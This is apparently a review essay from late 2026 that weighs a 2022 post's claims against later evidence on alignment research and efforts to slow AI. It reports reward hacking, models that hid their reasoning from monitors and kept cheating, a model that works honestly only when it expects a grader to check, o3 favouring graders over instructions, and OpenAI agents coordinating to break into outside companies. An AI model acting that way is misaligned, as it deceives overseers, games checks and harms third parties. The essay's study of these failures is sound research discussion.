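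These results support Christiano's view that reward hacking can be studied, since researchers reproduced it, measured it and traced a plausible cause. The results also count against Alfour's expectation that an AI would not misbehave in the real world until it was likely to succeed. But the first study came well before the attacks of July 2026 and did not prevent them. Researchers had learned of the problem from good feedback, but that feedback had not given them a dependable solution.

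The OpenAI case is also the closest thing so far to Alfour's larger system, because the coordination depended on messages between models rather than on any one model's weights. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who want AI development stopped, describe agents that debated, pressured one another and chose leaders (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2026). If their account is right, the agents planned in words that people could have read. Alfour's hardest case, a harmful system whose parts contain no trace of the plan, remains hypothetical.

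### Do the fixes generalise?

Using a monitor to catch and penalise cheating during training is an incomplete fix, because the model is still rewarded for any cheating the monitor misses and so learns to do it. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Rogero cites evidence that models penalised in this way can hide their reasoning and go on cheating. Alfour had correctly predicted a similar problem with training against interpretability tools, and Christiano had correctly replied that researchers could test for it in advance.

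In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used monitors to detect cheating during training. They confined what the model learned from the detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This removed even some cheating that the monitors could not detect, but only in small models with simple monitors.

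A more widely discussed fix is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested in four settings. During training, the developer asks for the bad behaviour, for instance by telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody has asked. In all four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the wanted skill. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

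The best evidence for generalisation comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods against ten failings, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is early support for Christiano's hope that AI would speed up the solution as well as the problem.

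But Chen and colleagues chose failings that existing benchmarks can measure, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to supervise. One such problem is getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is the gap in Christiano's scheme. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that a model may score well on a benchmark only because training taught it to game the benchmark. Alfour's complaint about poor feedback was too broad, but it holds for the problems that matter most with systems more capable than people.

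The last step of Christiano's scheme faces a further difficulty. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could fake a test result but does the work properly, only because it expects a grader to catch the fake. Rogero cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over following human instructions as training went on. If training produces models like this, a better supervisor will improve their behaviour only where they expect it to check.

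The post's complaint about optimizers still holds, except that many researchers now treat such cases as a warning. Its complaint about RLHF holds in a narrower form. RLHF makes models pleasant and useful in ordinary conversation, but it has not made them reliable on long tasks where cheating gives them an advantage. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

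### Truthfulness

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. In autumn 2026 the firm found large differences between leading models.

If two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 60% gives wrong answers to 18 of the other 30, while one with a rate of 10% gives wrong answers to three.

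Miotti and Alfour wrote that no one knew how to make language models truthful. That is no longer quite true, since some leading models guess much less often than others, though a model can also guess less by declining to answer too readily. Christiano's explanation, that models are untruthful mainly because their capability is limited, has not fully held up either, since the leading models would then all guess about equally often. How developers train a model seems to matter a great deal.

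### Interpretability and prediction

Interpretability is past its early stages, but researchers cannot yet use it to show that a model is safe. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects it to help demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks the tools are worth having for the systems that come before it. Henry adds that some of today's tools assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal space, and that researchers will need other tools if this stops being true. Alfour gave Christiano almost the same example in 2022. The phrase "completely in the dark" is now too strong, but the underlying complaint is still valid.

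The fifth failing, that no one can predict what a new model will be able to do, also remains. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Even finished models have become difficult to measure. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models.

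### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's report also contains one of the fullest public arguments that a leading company's models were safe enough. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known misalignment would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

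Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither.

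This is probably the most important evidence on whether alignment research can succeed in time, because limited capability keeps models safe only temporarily, especially at the pace of improvement METR found at Anthropic. For the risk to stay low, safeguards and alignment training will have to provide the protection that the models' weaknesses provided in July 2026, and the fixes tested so far are not yet reliable enough to do that.

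## Should slowing AI come before more research?

If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, alignment research has to catch up before models become strong. People can make that more likely by speeding up the research or by delaying strong models. Anyone who puts a slowdown first is claiming that an extra year of work or million dollars does more good delaying AGI than advancing alignment. Short timelines and hard problems are not enough to establish this, because it also depends on how much extra effort can speed up the research and on the downsides of a year of delay.

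### How much delay would be needed?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alignment needs ten years of work at today's pace and AGI is five years away. If extra money and people make research 20% faster, the work takes 8.3 years (10 ÷ 1.2), so AGI would have to come 3.3 years later for alignment to be solved first. If they made research twice as fast, the work would take five years and no delay would be needed.

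In the 20% case, making the whole field another 1% faster saves about a month. A campaigner with a 1% chance of bringing about the full 3.3-year delay gains 12 days on average, and would need a chance of about 2.5% to match that month. Few people can do either, but someone choosing between research and advocacy has to compare these two quantities. The choice also depends on skills, so a good interpretability researcher with no gift for politics should probably keep doing research even if the field has too few campaigners.

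Slowing AI and doing more research also help each other. With a two-year delay, research would need to speed up by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

AI itself may change both when alignment is solved and when AGI arrives. If it doubles the pace of alignment research and of capabilities, alignment takes five years instead of ten, but AGI arrives in two and a half years instead of five, which is still two and a half years before alignment is solved. Faster research removes the need for delay only if AGI does not also come sooner.

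Research may also go more slowly during a delay. In the 20% case, researchers have done six of the ten years' work by the time AGI would have arrived. The other four years' work takes 3.3 years at the same speed, but 6.7 years if researchers work half as fast because they have no newer models to study. If the remaining problems appear only in models that the delay prevents, no delay is long enough to solve them.

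### Eight arguments against slowing down

Miotti and Alfour listed eight arguments against slowing down but did not rebut any of them. They wrote only that "arguments are soldiers" and that far more people had an interest in promoting the race than in slowing it. That may be true, but an argument can be right even if the person making it has an interest in the race.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had given better answers to most of these arguments two months earlier, and a LessWrong reader linked to it under the post. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, only tentatively favoured slowing AI and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the idea.

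One of the eight arguments is that AGI is not very dangerous, so people should have its benefits as soon as possible. Grace replied that in surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. If AGI is delayed, some people will die of diseases it might have cured, but Grace hoped that narrower AI systems could provide much of the medical benefit without the danger.

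Two more arguments concern rivals, either an authoritarian country or a less careful company, that might get AGI first. Grace tested this idea with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes the other's ten. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. Your average result is then:

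| | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold off | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's example, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so two players who trust each other will both hold off. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never is if it is above 90%. Grace made up the numbers, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But they show why people who agree about the rivalry can disagree about racing, because they give different odds of disaster.

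Some readers of the post doubted that trust was possible. One pointed out that Western countries had tried hard to stop North Korea's missiles and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and failed, and saw no realistic way to stop China from building AGI. Another thought that regulation in one country would only move the work elsewhere. A third replied that slowing American companies could gain a few years, and that China would be easier to persuade if the United States were not racing ahead itself.

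Grace's evidence that countries can hold back comes from technologies such as human cloning, which hardly any country pursues even though no treaty binds them all. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These examples are encouraging but not very similar to AGI, because a country that gives up cloning loses little military power. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this objection to a comparison with the ban on chemical weapons in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that AGI would be the most useful invention ever, so every country would gain enormously by refusing to sign a treaty or by cheating on it.

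Two other arguments are that stronger AI will help with safety, either because researchers can use it to do the work or because whoever gets it first will have longer to study it. Grace thought this plausible. If the world can manage only a limited slowdown, it may be better to save it until the models are most useful for research. But that is a reason to slow down later, and by late 2026 it may have been time to start. AI agents could already beat experienced researchers at fixing some measurable failings, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

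Another argument against a pause is that an AGI built early would have less computing power to improve itself or take over. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as a pause ended. The 3.3-year delay in the example would increase computing power per dollar only about 2.5 times. This is a serious objection to a pause of decades that lets chip development continue, but a fairly minor one to a short pause.

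The seventh argument is that developers should carry on until a big accident makes the public and politicians take AGI seriously. One reader of the post proposed connecting weak models to the internet so that they would do visible harm before stronger ones existed. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and calls for a slowdown grew afterwards. But nobody can ensure that an accident is both frightening and survivable, and preparing laws beforehand would make any accident more useful.

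The last argument is that policymakers do not understand AI and will fail if they intervene. Grace answered that slowing a broad field takes much less understanding than improving it. US regulators, for example, blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The example shows that clumsy rules can cause long delays, even to things people need. Belrose feared that a pause would slow safety research in the same way, because researchers would need government approval to do it.

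### Would a pause backfire?

Belrose's main objection was that alignment researchers need strong models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly did theory, little of which had proved useful in Belrose's view. Belrose argued that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would bring those conditions back.

The evidence since then partly supports this. Much of what researchers now know about cheating and sabotage comes from models built after GPT-4, and a pause in 2023 would have prevented their development. Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned, and expected training to remove almost any secret plan because it can adjust every part of a network. But when training penalised some models, they learned to hide their reasoning and kept cheating.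 A pause that began now would still leave researchers with things to test, because they would have powerful models with known faults they cannot yet fix.

Belrose also expected AI to progress gradually without a pause, but thought that after one, developers would catch up all at once and have little time to correct mistakes. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the 2023 debate, includes the same objection and the worry that the companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety.

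By 2026 it was less clear that progress would be gradual without a pause. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", as co-author Thomas Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). In their scenario, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI would keep advancing under this plan, so researchers would keep getting better models to study. But the plan depends on the two countries reaching a deal and keeping to it.

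Belrose thought a global pause was unlikely, and that a successful one would be worse than none, because a government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would require a far less powerful government. But as chips improve, smaller installations become dangerous, and inspectors would have to check more places. A short pause largely avoids this problem, but it might end before the research is done.

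### How the authors turned to advocacy

Miotti and Alfour later argued openly for stopping AGI development.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Leahy and Alfour (signing as Gabe) wrote that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped. They put the chance that continued progress kills everyone at more than 10%. They accused people in AI safety of believing this privately while publicly supporting weaker measures, above all responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They singled out Christiano for staying silent.

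The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if only $15 seems achievable. The reply is right about honesty, but it does not answer the essay's practical point. If everyone asks only for what seems achievable, politicians will underestimate how many experts want AGI development to stop, and stopping will still seem unachievable.

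Alfour and Miotti set out their position more fully in 2024. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, gathered their arguments about the AGI race into one document, which critics of the 2023 post had wanted. In October, Miotti and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for governments. In the first phase, countries pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those controls.

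A twenty-year pause is much longer than the illustrative example requires. If AGI is five years away, the pause would give researchers 25 years in all, enough to finish even at 40% of today's pace. A pause this long makes sense for people who expect research to be slow, but Belrose's objections about computing power and enforcement apply most strongly to long pauses.

Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, now takes this case to legislators. Its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies leading to it, and then to inform every relevant person in the democratic process. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a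 ban was not the right approach. The campaign has made the idea respectable in Parliament but has not yet slowed AI development.

MIRI, an older alignment organisation, made a similar change. After focusing on technical research for most of its history, it announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and concluded that governments had to stop the most dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, later written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI.

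MIRI's decision follows the reasoning of the worked example that if research cannot finish in time, extra time helps more than extra research. But MIRI's own experience is weak evidence that research cannot finish, because the work that failed was theoretical. Belrose saw that failure as a reason to experiment on real models.

### What companies and governments have done

The post's claim that no major AI company had shown interest in slowing down was out of date within a week. On 24 February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. OpenAI was showing interest in slowing down later, and it did not commit to a date or a trigger.

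On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing, and that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before.

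The following month, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stressed. OpenAI said in response that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress accelerated enough, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, which is very close to the position OpenAI took in February 2023.

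Still, staff at rival companies now know from the letter that many of their counterparts are worried too, which is something Conjecture had wanted from its 2022 discussions. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the companies think disaster is likely enough, their position is closer to Grace's game, in which each would hold off if it trusted the others to do so. In that case, ways to check what rivals are doing could help a great deal.

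There has been more talk of slowing AI than action. Anthropic had paused some of its training by 2 September, after the agent break-ins (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So the post's other claim, that no major company had taken part in slowing down, is no longer strictly true. But a week later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

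Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments had to set safeguards. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Britain promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. In 2023, readers of the post had expected China to block an agreement, but at this meeting the objection came from the United States, which has the leading companies.

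President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

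### The forecasts of 2022

In their December 2022 debate, Christiano expected the companies to put 5–50% of investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1–5%. The companies do not publish figures that would show whose forecast was closer. OpenAI made the clearest promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received that share.

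Even a company's full accounts might not settle the question, because RLHF makes a model both safer and a better product. Counting RLHF as alignment work could move a company from Alfour's range into Christiano's. Both men anticipated this problem. Alfour thought it would be hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations, and Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the money and say it was not going to real alignment work.

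Christiano also forecast delays of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and of one to two years in the median case where things were going badly. Alfour agreed, largely because the leading companies were worried themselves. In the illustrative example, even a two-year delay would fall well short of the 3.3 years required.

Events by late 2026 probably fit the milder case. Models had attacked real companies, but METR still thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. The companies' worries may have delayed them by three to six months, but nobody could tell, because nobody knows how fast they would have gone otherwise. METR did measure an acceleration. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before would have to stop work for six months of every year to return to its old pace.
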